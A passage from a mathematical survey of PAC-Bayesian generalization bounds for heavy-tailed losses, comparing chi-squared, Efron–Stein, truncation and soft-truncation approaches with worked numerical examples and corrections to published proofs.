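The proof scheme comes from *PAC-Bayesian Bounds based on the Rényi Divergence* (Bégin, Germain and colleagues, 2016), which applies it to i.i.d. data with the 0–1 loss. In that setting the number of errors follows a binomial distribution, so the moment term can be calculated directly, and for $p=2$ it is at most $1/(4n)$. Alquier and Guedj instead left the moment as a separate term in their theorem, to be bounded by whatever method suits the data.

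### Why squares are enough here

Picard-Weibel and Guedj (2022), in *On change of measure inequalities for f-divergences*, recover the theorem by a route that shows how the choice of divergence dictates the moment. Every convex $f$ has a conjugate $f^*(t)=\sup_{x\ge0}\{xt-f(x)\}$, and by construction $xt\le f(x)+f^*(t)$ for every $x\ge0$ and every $t$. Put the density ratio in place of $x$ and a function $h(\theta)$ in place of $t$, and average under the prior. The result is

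$$\mathbb{E}_\rho[h]\le D_f(\rho\|\pi)+\mathbb{E}_\pi[f^*(h)].$$

For $f(x)=x\ln x$ the conjugate is $e^{t-1}$, so the bound involves the exponential moment. For $f(x)=x^2-1$ the conjugate is $t^2/4+1$ when $t\ge0$, so a second moment is enough. Rescaling $h$ by $1/\gamma$ and choosing the best $\gamma$ turns the sum into the product $\sqrt{(1+\chi^2)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[h^2]}$, as in the Cauchy–Schwarz step.

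A divergence that grows faster as the posterior moves away from the prior thus requires only a weaker moment. Picard-Weibel and Guedj also show that an inequality of this form with the KL divergence can hold for all posteriors only if $h$ has a finite exponential moment. KL bounds are still possible for losses with finite variance, because $h$ can be a truncated or otherwise corrected version of the raw deviation.

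### Independent samples with finite variance

Now take $p=q=2$ and independent samples. The expected squared deviation of an average is its variance, so $M_2=s^2/n$, where

$$s^2=\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\pi}\big[\mathrm{Var}(\ell(\theta))\big]$$

is the variance of the loss, averaged over the prior. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every posterior satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_\rho[R]\le\mathbb{E}_\rho[r]+\sqrt{\frac{s^2\,\big(1+\chi^2(\rho\|\pi)\big)}{n\delta}}.$$

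The samples need not share a distribution. If their distributions differ, $s^2$ is also an average over the samples. The samples need not be independent either, because the proof only requires each predictor's losses on different samples to be uncorrelated.

Because $s^2$ is an average, some predictors may have a very large variance as long as the prior gives them little weight. Restatements often drop this advantage. For example, *SMI* (2026), a paper on checking whether a model has unlearned data, proves the inequality again by Cauchy–Schwarz but assumes one constant bounds the variance of every predictor.

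Alquier and Guedj note that the rate $n^{-1/2}$ cannot improve without further assumptions, since the central limit theorem gives fluctuations of that size even for a single predictor. The theorem still applies if the loss has only a finite $q$-th moment with $q$ between 1 and 2. An inequality that von Bahr and Esseen proved in 1965 shows that $M_q$ then shrinks like $n^{1-q}$, which gives the same $n^{-(1-1/q)}$ rate as before.

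### Squared loss with fourth moments

Alquier and Guedj's example is linear regression. The features $X$ form a vector, the predictor $\theta$ is a vector of weights, and the loss is $(Y-\langle\theta,X\rangle)^2$. Applying $(a+b)^2\le2a^2+2b^2$ twice gives

$$\ell(\theta)^2\le 8\big(Y^4+\|\theta\|^4\|X\|^4\big).$$

The variance of the loss is at most the mean of its square. Averaging over the data and the prior therefore yields

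$$s^2\le\kappa=8\big(\mathbb{E}[Y^4]+\tau\,\mathbb{E}[\|X\|^4]\big),\qquad \tau=\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\pi}[\|\theta\|^4].$$

So the bound holds with $\kappa$ in place of $s^2$ whenever the outcome, the features and the prior all have finite fourth moments.

For example, suppose a single feature $X$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and $Y=X+\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ follows a Student distribution with five degrees of freedom. This distribution has a fourth moment of 25 and no finite moment of order five or higher. With a standard normal prior on the one weight, $\tau=3$, $\mathbb{E}[Y^4]=36$ and $\kappa=312$. The exact value of $s^2$ is 35.6, so the two crude inequalities make the quantity inside the square root almost nine times larger.

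Suppose the posterior is normal with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1. Then $1+\chi^2\approx11.7$. At $n=10{,}000$ and $\delta=0.05$, the gap is at most 0.91 with the exact variance and 2.70 with $\kappa$. The posterior's true risk is 1.68, and always predicting zero has a risk of 2.67. The exact variance gives a certificate of about 2.59, slightly below the risk of predicting zero, and $\kappa$ gives about 4.38, well above it. Both calculations use moments that are unknown in practice, and estimating a fourth moment from heavy-tailed data is harder than estimating the risk itself.

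The prior's scale matters more as the number of features grows. With ten features, each equal to $\pm1$, and a standard normal prior on each weight, the feature term contributes 96,000 to $\kappa$. Reducing the prior standard deviation to $1/\sqrt{10}$ per weight lowers that contribution to 960.

### What the bound pays for confidence

The confidence parameter enters the bound as $1/\sqrt\delta$, whereas it enters the classical bound as $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)}$. Rodríguez-Gálvez, Rivasplata and colleagues (2024) point out in *A note on generalization bounds for losses with finite moments* that at $\delta=0.05$, $1/\delta$ is 20 while $\ln(1/\delta)$ is about 3.

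In the earlier example of 100 spam filters, 10,000 messages and a uniform prior, the 0–1 loss has a variance of at most 1/4, and a posterior on a single filter has $1+\chi^2=100$. At 95% confidence, the chi-squared bound on the gap is $\sqrt{0.25\cdot100/(10{,}000\cdot0.05)}\approx0.224$, compared with 0.0195 from the KL bound. At 99.9% confidence, the KL bound rises to 0.024 and the chi-squared bound to 1.58, which is vacuous.

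The weaker dependence on $\delta$ comes from Markov's inequality. Applied to a square, it is Chebyshev's inequality, which must hold for every distribution with the given variance. Alquier and Guedj acknowledge that Jean-Yves Audibert and Olivier Catoni obtained a better dependence on $\delta$ in 2011 under comparable fourth-moment assumptions. That improvement required a more complicated estimator than the average loss.

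### What it pays for complexity

With a uniform prior over $K$ predictors and a posterior concentrated on one of them, $1+\chi^2$ is $K$, while the KL divergence is only $\ln K$. Chebyshev's inequality with a union bound gives the same result. If each predictor gets a share of $\delta$ proportional to its variance, the gap for every predictor is at most $\sqrt{Ks^2/(n\delta)}$. The chi-squared divergence extends this union bound to arbitrary posteriors, just as the KL divergence extends the union bound that gives $\ln K$.

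Spreading the posterior reduces the complexity term $1+\chi^2$, which falls to $K/m$ if the posterior is uniform over $m$ of the $K$ predictors. But in general $\mathrm{KL}\le\ln(1+\chi^2)$, so the complexity term is at least $e^{\mathrm{KL}}$. The 80-bit adapter of Lamb and colleagues has a KL divergence of about 63, so its complexity term is at least roughly $2\times10^{27}$, and no data set would be large enough to offset it.

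A small KL divergence also does not guarantee a finite chi-squared divergence. If the prior is a standard normal and the posterior is a normal with the same mean and twice the variance, the KL divergence is 0.15 but the chi-squared divergence is infinite. The density ratio grows so fast in the tails that its square has an infinite mean under the prior.

Ohnishi and Honorio (2020), in *Novel Change of Measure Inequalities with Applications to PAC-Bayesian Bounds*, state a version in which $1+\chi^2$ enters through its fourth root instead of its square root. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues restate it. The proof applies Chebyshev's inequality to one predictor at a time and then uses the result as if it held for all predictors at once. A small example contradicts the claim. Suppose there is one sample and 100 predictors whose losses are independent of one another, each with variance $\sigma^2$.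 At $\delta=0.05$, the stated bound limits the gap for any single predictor to $14.1\sigma$. Let each loss fall below its mean by slightly more than this with probability just under 0.25%, exceed its mean by the same amount with the same probability, and otherwise equal its mean. The probability that some predictor violates the bound is then about 22%, although the bound should fail with probability at most 5%.

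### Higher powers for lighter tails

For a posterior on one of $K$ predictors, the theorem bounds the gap by $(KM_q/\delta)^{1/q}$. Because of the exponent $1/q$, a larger $q$ weakens the dependence on both $K$ and $\delta$, provided the loss has enough moments to keep $M_q$ finite.

Sub-Gaussian losses have all of them. With $c=\sigma^2/2$ in their definition, $M_q\le2(q\sigma^2/n)^{q/2}$ for every $q\ge2$, and the bound on the gap becomes

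$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac qn}\left(\frac{2K}{\delta}\right)^{1/q}.$$

The first factor grows with $q$ and the second falls. Their product is smallest at $q=2\ln(2K/\delta)$, where the second factor equals $\sqrt e$ and the product is $\sqrt{2e\,\sigma^2\ln(2K/\delta)/n}$. The dependence on $K$ and $1/\delta$ is logarithmic again, with a somewhat worse constant than in the classical proof.

For the 100 spam filters at 95% confidence, the powers compare as follows.

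| Quantity the proof averages | What it requires of the loss | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Square of the deviation | Finite variance | 0.224 |
| Fourth power | Finite fourth moment | 0.044 |
| Power 16.6, the best choice above | Sub-Gaussian | 0.034 |
| Exponential, with the KL divergence | Sub-Gaussian | 0.0195 |

Moving from the square to the fourth power gives most of the improvement, so it is worth checking whether the loss has a finite fourth moment before using only the second. But with squared error, a finite fourth moment of the loss requires a finite eighth moment of the prediction error.

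Bégin and colleagues saw the same effect in experiments. They trained weighted votes of decision stumps and small decision trees on a data set of 8,124 mushrooms, sampling with replacement so that they knew the true risk. Their bounds were nearly at their tightest at $p=1.1$, which corresponds to $q=11$, and were slightly tighter there than the KL bounds. They left the chi-squared version out of their plots because it was much looser. *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds* (2026) starts from a different change of measure and obtains a bound of order $n^{-1/2}$ in which a power divergence and $1/\delta$ both appear only inside logarithms.

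### The posterior that minimises the bound

For a fixed $\lambda$, the posterior that minimises the KL bound is the exponentially weighted Gibbs distribution. The chi-squared bound also has an explicit minimiser, and it looks quite different:

$$\frac{d\hat\rho}{d\pi}(\theta)\propto\big[\bar r-r(\theta)\big]_+,\qquad\text{where }\bar r\text{ solves}\quad\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\pi}\Big[\big[\bar r-r(\theta)\big]_+^2\Big]=\frac{M_2}{\delta}.$$

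The subscript $+$ means that negative values are replaced by zero. A predictor's weight falls linearly with its empirical risk and reaches zero at the threshold $\bar r$, whereas a Gibbs distribution gives every predictor a positive weight. For general $p$, Alquier and Guedj raise the bracket in the density to the power $1/(p-1)$ and the one in the equation for $\bar r$ to the power $q$. The threshold $\bar r$ is also the smallest value the bound can take, because Hölder's inequality holds with equality for this density.

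Suppose four filters have empirical error rates of 10%, 12%, 20% and 40%, with a uniform prior, $n=10{,}000$, $\delta=0.05$ and a variance of 1/4. Then $M_2/\delta=0.0005$ and the threshold is $\bar r=0.14$. The first two filters lie 0.04 and 0.02 below the threshold, so they receive weights of 2/3 and 1/3, and the other two receive zero. The posterior's average empirical error is 10.67% and the gap is at most 3.33 points, so the bound on its average true error is 14%. Putting all the weight on the filter with the lowest empirical error would give a bound of 14.47%.

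A Gibbs distribution with $\lambda$ tuned for these four filters, about 592, would weight the first filter about 140,000 times as heavily as the second. Concentration adds only a logarithmic term to the KL bound, so there is little reason to spread the weight. The chi-squared bound penalises concentration enough that a filter two points worse still gets a third of the weight. Computing the minimiser of the chi-squared bound also requires choosing a value for the variance, $M_2$, in advance, whereas the Gibbs distribution needs only $\lambda$.

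For infinite families of predictors, Alquier and Guedj assume that the prior gives weight at least $\gamma^d$ to the predictors whose empirical risk is within $\gamma$ of the lowest, for every small $\gamma$. The exponent $d$ plays the part of a dimension. The minimising posterior then has a risk of at most

$$\inf_\theta r(\theta)+2\left(\frac{M_q}{\delta}\right)^{1/(q+d)}.$$

(An earlier proposition in their paper states a faster rate because its optimisation step omits a root.) With $q=2$ and independent data, this excess shrinks like $n^{-1/(d+2)}$, so for $d=10$, halving it takes 4,096 times as much data. A KL bound for bounded losses, under the same condition on the prior, shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$ up to a logarithmic factor. Higher moments narrow the gap. With $q=10$ and the same $d$, the rate is $n^{-1/4}$, and halving the excess takes 16 times as much data.

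Alquier and Guedj concede that their approach "leads to sub-optimal rates in many cases". They recommend it for data to which the sharper methods do not apply. Their main example is a heavy-tailed time series, where bounding $M_2$ reduces to bounding the covariances between losses at different times.

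## Bounded second moments with the Kullback–Leibler divergence

A heavy-tailed loss does not have to cost a factor of $1/\sqrt\delta$ and an exponentially larger complexity term, as it does in the chi-squared bound. The KL change of measure needs a finite exponential moment, but the function inside the exponential need not be the raw deviation $R-r$. Kuzborskij and Szepesvári (2019), in *Efron-Stein PAC-Bayesian Inequalities*, subtract a variance term from the deviation before taking the exponential. Other authors shrink or discard the largest losses. Both methods keep the KL divergence and a logarithmic dependence on $1/\delta$. (Kuzborskij's 2018 paper with Christoph Lampert is a stability analysis of stochastic gradient descent, not a PAC-Bayes bound.)

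These bounds involve two quantities that are easy to confuse, the variance $\sigma^2(\theta)=\mathbb{E}[(\ell(\theta)-R(\theta))^2]$ and the raw second moment $m_2(\theta)=\mathbb{E}[\ell(\theta)^2]=\sigma^2(\theta)+R(\theta)^2$. A loss with mean 100 and variance 1 has a raw second moment of 10,001. For this loss, a bound proportional to $\sqrt{m_2}$ is about 100 times as wide as one proportional to $\sigma$ with the same constant.

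### Why subtracting a variance term works

Take any fixed numbers $a_1,\dots,a_n$ and give each a random sign $\varepsilon_k=\pm1$ by tossing a fair coin. For every $\lambda$,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\exp\left(\lambda\sum_{k=1}^n\varepsilon_k a_k-\frac{\lambda^2}{2}\sum_{k=1}^n a_k^2\right)\right]\le1.$$

The coins are independent, so it is enough to check one factor. The average of $e^{x}$ and $e^{-x}$ is $\cosh x$, which never exceeds $e^{x^2/2}$. Comparing the power series term by term proves this, since $x^{2j}/(2j)!$ is at most $x^{2j}/(2^jj!)$.

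The inequality holds for numbers of any size, because a very large number enters both the signed sum and the sum of squares. Suppose 99 of the numbers have size 1 and the last has size 1,000. The signed sum can range from −1,099 to 1,099, but the square root of the sum of squares is just over 1,000, so their ratio stays between about −1.1 and 1.1.

A second sample can supply the random signs that real losses lack. Let $X_k'$ be an independent draw from the distribution of the $k$-th sample $X_k$, and let $\ell_k'$ be the loss on it. The difference $\ell_k-\ell_k'$ is symmetric about zero, so its sign behaves like a fair coin toss whatever its magnitude, and the inequality applies. Nobody has to collect the second sample, because the proof averages over it.

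### The Efron–Stein variance proxy

Kuzborskij and Szepesvári prove their result for any function $f(S)$ of independent samples $S=(X_1,\dots,X_n)$, of which the average loss is one example. Write $S^{(k)}$ for the sample with $X_k$ replaced by $X_k'$. The Efron–Stein variance proxy, named after the statisticians Bradley Efron and Charles Stein, adds up the squared effects of these replacements:

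$$V^{\mathrm{ES}}=\sum_{k=1}^n\mathbb{E}\big[(f(S)-f(S^{(k)}))_+^2\,\big|\,S\big].$$

The subscript $+$ again turns negative values into zero. The Efron–Stein inequality states that the variance of $f(S)$ is at most $\mathbb{E}[V^{\mathrm{ES}}]$.

Older exponential inequalities bound the exponential moment of the deviation $f(S)-\mathbb{E}[f(S)]$ by that of $V^{\mathrm{ES}}$. This is no help with heavy tails, because $V^{\mathrm{ES}}$ contains squared losses, whose tails are heavier still. Kuzborskij and Szepesvári therefore use a semi-empirical version, which depends partly on the data and partly on their unknown distribution:

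$$V=\sum_{k=1}^n\mathbb{E}\big[(f(S)-f(S^{(k)}))^2\,\big|\,X_1,\dots,X_k\big].$$

It keeps the negative differences and averages over the samples after the $k$-th. Its value generally depends on the order of the samples, but not when $f$ is an average.

With $\Delta=f(S)-\mathbb{E}[f(S)]$, their key lemma is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\exp\left(\lambda\Delta-\frac{\lambda^2}{2}V\right)\right]\le1\quad\text{for every }\lambda.$$

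Probabilists call such a pair $(\Delta,\sqrt V)$ a canonical pair. The proof of the lemma splits $\Delta$ into $n$ steps, where the $k$-th step is the change in the expected value of $f(S)$ on learning $X_k$. Given all the other samples, $X_k$ and $X_k'$ are interchangeable, so the coin argument bounds the exponential for each step by 1. Applying this argument from the last sample back to the first gives the bound for the whole sum.

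Independence makes $X_k$ and $X_k'$ interchangeable. If every row is a copy of one message, a fresh draw in row $k$ stands out from the other rows, and the argument fails. Martingale bounds avoid this problem by conditioning each step on the past. The rows need not be identically distributed, because $X_k'$ only has to have the same distribution as $X_k$. *A note on a confidence bound of Kuzborskij and Szepesvári* (Rivasplata, 2020) makes this explicit and gives a shorter write-up of the proof, in which each sample may have its own distribution and even its own type of data. Rivasplata credits Kuzborskij and Szepesvári with showing that $(\Delta,\sqrt V)$ is a canonical pair, which made it possible to use existing tools for such pairs.

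### The PAC-Bayes theorem

Each predictor $\theta$ now has its own deviation $\Delta(\theta)$ and its own proxy $V(\theta)$. Fix the prior $\pi$, the confidence parameter $\delta$ and a number $y>0$ before seeing the data. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every posterior $\rho$ satisfies

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_\rho[\Delta]\big|\le\sqrt{2\big(\mathbb{E}_\rho[V]+y\big)\left(\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi)+\ln\frac1\delta+\frac12\ln\left(1+\frac{\mathbb{E}_\rho[V]}{y}\right)\right)}.$$

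The proof puts $h=\lambda\Delta-\lambda^2V/2$ into the KL change of measure. The lemma bounds the exponential moment of $h$ by 1 for each predictor, and hence also on average under the prior. This leaves the choice of $\lambda$. The best value, $\mathbb{E}_\rho[\Delta]/\mathbb{E}_\rho[V]$, depends on the data and on the unknown risk. Instead of picking one value, the proof averages the inequality over all $\lambda$, weighted by a normal distribution with mean zero and variance $1/y$. The integral has a closed form, and it shows that

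$$\sqrt{\frac{y}{y+\mathbb{E}_\rho[V]}}\;\exp\left(\frac{\mathbb{E}_\rho[\Delta]^2}{2(y+\mathbb{E}_\rho[V])}-\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi)\right)$$

has an expected value of at most 1. Markov's inequality then gives the theorem. This averaging technique, the method of mixtures, comes from work on self-normalised processes by Victor de la Peña, Tze Leung Lai and Qi-Man Shao. Kuzborskij and Szepesvári believe theirs is its first use in PAC-Bayes analysis.

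The published theorem has a larger last term, with $\frac12\ln(1+\mathbb{E}_\rho[V]/y)$ multiplied by $\ln(1/\delta)$. The proof first establishes the smaller version above, then loosens it.

The number $y$ is a guess at the size of the proxy. If $y$ equals $\mathbb{E}_\rho[V]$, the extra logarithm is only 0.35, but the factor in front doubles. In the next example, a value of $y$ about 13 times smaller than $\mathbb{E}_\rho[V]$ is close to optimal. The paper suggests the default $y=1/n^2$, which requires no knowledge of the proxy but makes the logarithm larger.

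### What the variance term is for an average loss

For the average loss, replacing one sample changes $r$ by $(\ell_k-\ell_k')/n$. Averaging the square over the fresh loss $\ell_k'$ gives, for identically distributed samples,

$$V(\theta)=\frac1{n^2}\sum_{k=1}^n\Big[(\ell_k(\theta)-R(\theta))^2+\sigma^2(\theta)\Big]\le\frac1{n^2}\sum_{k=1}^n\Big[\ell_k(\theta)^2+m_2(\theta)\Big].$$

The left-hand expression depends on the variance and the right-hand one on the raw second moment. Kuzborskij and Szepesvári use the right-hand one, which holds for non-negative losses because $(a-b)^2\le a^2+b^2$ for non-negative $a$ and $b$. This expression avoids the unknown risk inside the square but gives a wider bound when the mean loss is large compared with its spread. If the samples have different distributions, each has its own second moment, and $R$ is the average marginal risk.

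The expected value of $V$ is $2\sigma^2/n$, twice the variance of $r$. Half comes from the observed losses and half from the fresh ones. This doubling makes the bound about $\sqrt2$ times wider than a Gaussian approximation gives.

If one of the 100 spam filters has a 12% error rate both on the data and in truth, its raw second moment is 0.12. With a good choice of $y$, the bound on the gap at 95% confidence is 0.021, compared with 0.224 from the chi-squared bound. At 99.9% confidence it rises only to 0.026, while the chi-squared bound is vacuous.

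In the earlier regression example with Student noise, the posterior average of the raw second moment is 25.1, the KL divergence is 2.31 and $n=10{,}000$. If the observed squared losses also average 25.1, the gap is at most 0.27 with $y=0.0004$ and 0.35 with $y=1/n^2$. The published form of the theorem gives 0.32 and 0.50 respectively. The chi-squared bound gave 0.91, even with the exact variance. Part of the improvement over the chi-squared bound comes from averaging the second moment under the posterior instead of the prior, so predictors with weight under the prior but none under the posterior do not add to the variance term.

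### The fresh-data term

Kuzborskij and Szepesvári's theorem needs no assumptions about moments, as they say, because it holds trivially if the second moment is infinite. But computing a numerical value for the bound requires a value for $m_2(\theta)$, which is not known from the data.

No other method could avoid this. Suppose a loss equals $M$ with probability $10^{-6}$ and is zero otherwise. With probability 99%, a sample of 10,000 contains only zero losses. The risk is $M/10^6$, which can be arbitrarily large. A valid upper bound at 95% confidence therefore needs outside information, such as a cap on the loss or a known limit on its second moment.

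For losses between 0 and 1, Kuzborskij and Szepesvári do obtain a fully empirical bound, which uses a second application of their theorem to estimate the fresh-data term. When the observed squared losses are close to zero, the bound is of order $(1+\mathrm{KL})/n$, up to logarithmic factors. (Their proof uses the inequality $(a^2-b^2)^2\le2(a-b)^2$, which is false for $a=1$ and $b=0.9$. Replacing the 2 with a 4 corrects it and changes only the constants.)

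If $m_2$ must be known anyway, a simpler argument gives a tighter upper bound on the risk of a non-negative loss. It rests on the inequality $e^{-u}\le1-u+u^2/2$ for $u\ge0$, which Kuzborskij and Szepesvári use elsewhere in their paper to bound a sum of weights from below. Taking $u=\lambda\ell/n$ and averaging,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[e^{-\lambda\ell/n}\right]\le1-\frac{\lambda}{n}R+\frac{\lambda^2}{2n^2}m_2\le\exp\left(-\frac{\lambda}{n}R+\frac{\lambda^2}{2n^2}m_2\right).$$

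Multiplying over the samples and continuing as in the classical proof gives, for a $\lambda$ fixed in advance and with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\mathbb{E}_\rho[R]\le\mathbb{E}_\rho[r]+\frac{\lambda}{2n}\mathbb{E}_\rho[m_2]+\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi)+\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda}.$$

This is Catoni's bound with $m_2/2$ in place of the $1/8$ that applies when the loss is between 0 and 1. In the regression example the best $\lambda$ is about 65, which bounds the gap by 0.16. Halving or doubling $\lambda$ raises the bound to 0.20, still below the 0.27 from the Efron–Stein bound. Because $R-\ell$ never exceeds $R$, a Bernstein-type argument can replace $m_2$ with the variance, which gives 0.15.

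The theorem of Kuzborskij and Szepesvári is more general in other ways. It bounds the deviation in both directions, does not require choosing $\lambda$, allows negative losses in its variance form, and covers functions that are not averages.

### Importance weights without a cap

Importance weighting provides such a function, and here the fresh-data term causes no trouble. In off-policy evaluation, one policy for choosing actions has generated the data, and the aim is to estimate how well another would do. For example, a website has been showing one of two page layouts at random and wants to know the average reward under different proportions. Let $\pi_b(a)$ be the probability of action $a$ under the policy that collected the data, and $\pi_t(a)$ its probability under the target policy. Each observed reward $Y_k$, between 0 and 1, gets the weight $W_k=\pi_t(A_k)/\pi_b(A_k)$, where $A_k$ is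 the action taken. The weighted importance sampling estimate is

$$\hat v=\frac{\sum_k W_kY_k}{\sum_k W_k}.$$

The weights are very large for actions that were rare in the data but are common under the target policy, and in some problems they are unbounded. The usual remedy is to cap them, which biases the estimate and requires tuning the cap. The estimate is also not an average of independent terms, because all the weights share one denominator.

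The Efron–Stein approach requires only a bound on how much one sample can change $\hat v$. Removing sample $k$ changes the estimate by at most that sample's share of the total weight, $W_k/\sum_jW_j$, because rewards lie between 0 and 1. The proxy is therefore at most twice a sum of squared shares, where half the shares use the observed weights and half use fresh ones. Both policies are known, so the distribution of the weights is known too, and simulation can evaluate the proxy to any accuracy.

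Suppose the old policy showed layout A 1% of the time and the target policy would show it half the time. A visitor who saw A has a weight of 50, and one who saw B has a weight of about 0.505. The average squared weight is 25.25, so 10,000 visits carry about as much information as 396 visits under the target policy. At 95% confidence, $\hat v$ exceeds its expected value by at most about 0.31. This bound is wide, since the standard deviation of $\hat v$ is at most about 0.025 if the target policy's true value is 0.5. Each inequality in the proof loses a constant factor, and the first assumes that removing a sample always has the largest possible effect.

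The estimate is also slightly biased, so the paper multiplies it by a factor below 1 to obtain a lower bound on the true value. Inside an expectation, the proof replaces the random total weight with a likely lower limit, which ignores the rare samples with a smaller total. Subtracting the probability of such samples corrects this, since $\hat v$ never exceeds 1. With that correction, an estimate of 0.70 guarantees a true value of at least about 0.33. A PAC-Bayes version covers the case where the target policy is chosen from a large family using the data.

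### Truncating the loss

Alquier's 2006 doctoral thesis instead splits the loss at a level $T$. The capped loss $\min(\ell,T)$ is bounded, so any classical PAC-Bayes bound applies to it. The remainder, $\max(\ell-T,0)$, has expected value $\int_T^\infty P(\ell>t)\,dt$. If the $p$-th raw moment $m_p=\mathbb{E}[\ell^p]$ is finite, this is at most a constant times $m_p/T^{p-1}$. Increasing $T$ shrinks the remainder but widens the range of the capped loss.

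Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues combine this idea with a sharp bound for bounded losses. In simplified form, their result for a fixed $T$ is that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, for all posteriors and all $\gamma>1$,

$$\mathbb{E}_\rho[R]\le\gamma\ln\left(\frac{\gamma}{\gamma-1}\right)\mathbb{E}_\rho[r_T]+\gamma\,T\,\frac{C}{n}+\frac{m_p}{T^{p-1}},$$

where $r_T$ is the empirical risk of the truncated loss and $C$ is the KL divergence plus $\ln(1/\delta)$ and a term of order $\ln n$. Alquier had set $T=\sqrt n$, which limits the rate to $n^{-1/2}$ however many moments the loss has. Choosing $T$ to balance the last two terms makes them of order $m_p^{1/p}(C/n)^{(p-1)/p}$. That is $n^{-1/2}$ for $p=2$ and approaches $1/n$ as $p$ grows. To make $T$ depend on the KL divergence without invalidating the theorem, the authors divide the possible values of the divergence into cases, as they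 do for light-tailed losses.

Their version sets the loss to zero above $T$ instead of capping it, but keeps Alquier's formula for the remainder. That formula omits the additional $T\cdot P(\ell>T)$ discarded by setting the loss to zero. For $p\le2$ the final bound remains valid because their constant is large enough to cover this term. For $p>2$ the constant in the optimised bound has to increase by up to about a third, which does not affect the rate.

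A more important qualification is that the factor $\gamma\ln(\gamma/(\gamma-1))$ in front of the empirical risk is always greater than 1. At $\gamma=2$ it is 1.39, so even with unlimited data the bound exceeds the empirical risk by 39%. A large $\gamma$ brings the factor close to 1, but $\gamma$ also multiplies the complexity term. For $p=2$, the best choice of $\gamma$ leaves a gap between risk and empirical risk of order $n^{-1/3}$ unless the empirical risk is close to zero. The $1/n$ rate for large $p$ has the same limitation, as the central limit theorem implies.

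In the regression example, this bound on the gap is about 1.0, compared with 0.16 from the one-sided argument with the same second moment. The truncation level is about 67, which removes around four of the 10,000 losses. As Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues note in their monograph, $R\le m_p^{1/p}$ holds without any data, which gives a trivial limit of 5.0 here. Truncation improves on that limit, but the factor on the empirical risk makes the bound much looser than the best available.

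Their comparison with the chi-squared bound uses a loss better suited to truncation. With $n=10{,}000$, $\delta=0.025$, a chi-squared divergence of 200, an empirical risk of 0.025 and a variance of 1, the chi-squared bound on the risk is 0.92 and theirs is about 0.17. Their bound multiplies the empirical risk by 1.58, but this adds only 0.015 because the empirical risk is much smaller than the standard deviation.

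That comparison uses a second theorem, stated in terms of the variance. Its proof starts from the bound for $p=2$, splits the raw second moment into a variance and a squared risk, and moves the squared risk to the left-hand side, which leaves a factor that approaches 1 as $n$ grows. This argument is sound for a posterior on a single predictor. For a spread-out posterior, the variance of the loss of a randomly drawn predictor also includes the variation in risk between predictors, which the published proof omits. Adding the posterior variance of $R(\theta)$ to $\sigma^2$ fills this gap.

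### Holland's soft truncation

Holland (2019), in *PAC-Bayes under potentially heavy tails*, replaces the empirical risk with an estimate that shrinks large losses smoothly:

$$r_\psi(\theta)=\frac sn\sum_{i=1}^n\psi\left(\frac{\ell_i(\theta)}{s}\right),\qquad \psi(u)=\begin{cases}u-u^3/6,&0\le u\le\sqrt2,\\2\sqrt2/3,&u>\sqrt2.\end{cases}$$

The function $\psi$, due to Catoni and Ilaria Giulini, is almost the identity for small $u$ and constant for large $u$. The scale $s$ determines what counts as large. For a single predictor, Holland sets $s^2=nm_2/(2\ln(1/\delta))$, which gives $s\approx205$ when $m_2=25.1$, $n=10{,}000$ and $\delta=0.05$. A loss of 10 counts as 9.996, and a loss of 1,000 counts as 193. With probability at least $1-2\delta$, the estimate differs from the true risk by at most $\sqrt{2m_2\ln(1/\delta)/n}$, even if the loss has no finite moment above the second.

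This bound uses the raw second moment, and Holland suggests first removing part of the mean, using some of the sample to estimate the mean roughly and the rest to estimate the difference from it. For 10,000 samples of a loss with mean 10,000 and variance 1, the direct bound is about 245. Using half of the sample for the rough estimate reduces it to about 12. With the variance alone in the formula it would be 0.024, so the remaining mean still accounts for most of the bound after one round of centring.

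The PAC-Bayes theorem needs more. It assumes a common upper limit $M_2$ on the raw second moments of all predictors, and another on their third moments. The regression example violates both conditions, because the normal prior allows weights of any size, and the third moment of a squared error is the sixth moment of the noise, which is infinite for five degrees of freedom. Up to smaller terms, the theorem states that

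$$\mathbb{E}_\rho[R]\le\mathbb{E}_\rho[r_\psi]+\frac1{\sqrt n}\left(\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi)+\frac12\ln\frac{8\pi M_2}{\delta^2}+M_2+\nu_n-1\right).$$

The term $\nu_n$ is the ratio of the prior averages of $e^{\sqrt n(R-r_\psi)}$ and $e^{R-r_\psi}$. It depends on the true risks, so it cannot be computed. Holland acknowledges that it may grow with $n$ and that in the worst case the bound might not shrink at all. He concludes that the PAC-Bayes method is clearly limited under heavy tails and that some concession is unavoidable, such as a slower rate or a worse dependence on $\delta$.

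Tying the scale to $\lambda$ avoids the extra term. The function satisfies $-\psi(u)\le\ln(1-u+u^2/2)$, which with $s=n/\lambda$ bounds the exponential moment of $\lambda(R-r_\psi)$ by $e^{\lambda^2m_2/(2n)}$. The rest of the classical proof then gives the one-sided bound from the fresh-data discussion, with $r_\psi$ in place of $r$. For a non-negative loss, $r_\psi$ is never larger than $r$, so the new bound is at least as tight. It uses no third moment and no common limit on the second moments. However, the scale must be chosen in advance, and the best choice depends on $\delta$ and the KL divergence. With a union bound over a short list of candidate scales, a poor guess loosens the bound by only a small logarithmic term.

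### Losses with infinite variance

If the variance is infinite, so is the raw second moment, and every bound in terms of $m_2$ becomes vacuous. A lower moment can take its place. For $p$ between 1.3 and 2 and every $u\ge0$, $e^{-u}\le1-u+u^p/2$ (for $p$ closer to 1, the $1/2$ has to increase towards 1). The same proof then gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\rho[R]\le\mathbb{E}_\rho[r]+\frac12\left(\frac\lambda n\right)^{p-1}\mathbb{E}_\rho[m_p]+\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi)+\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda}.$$

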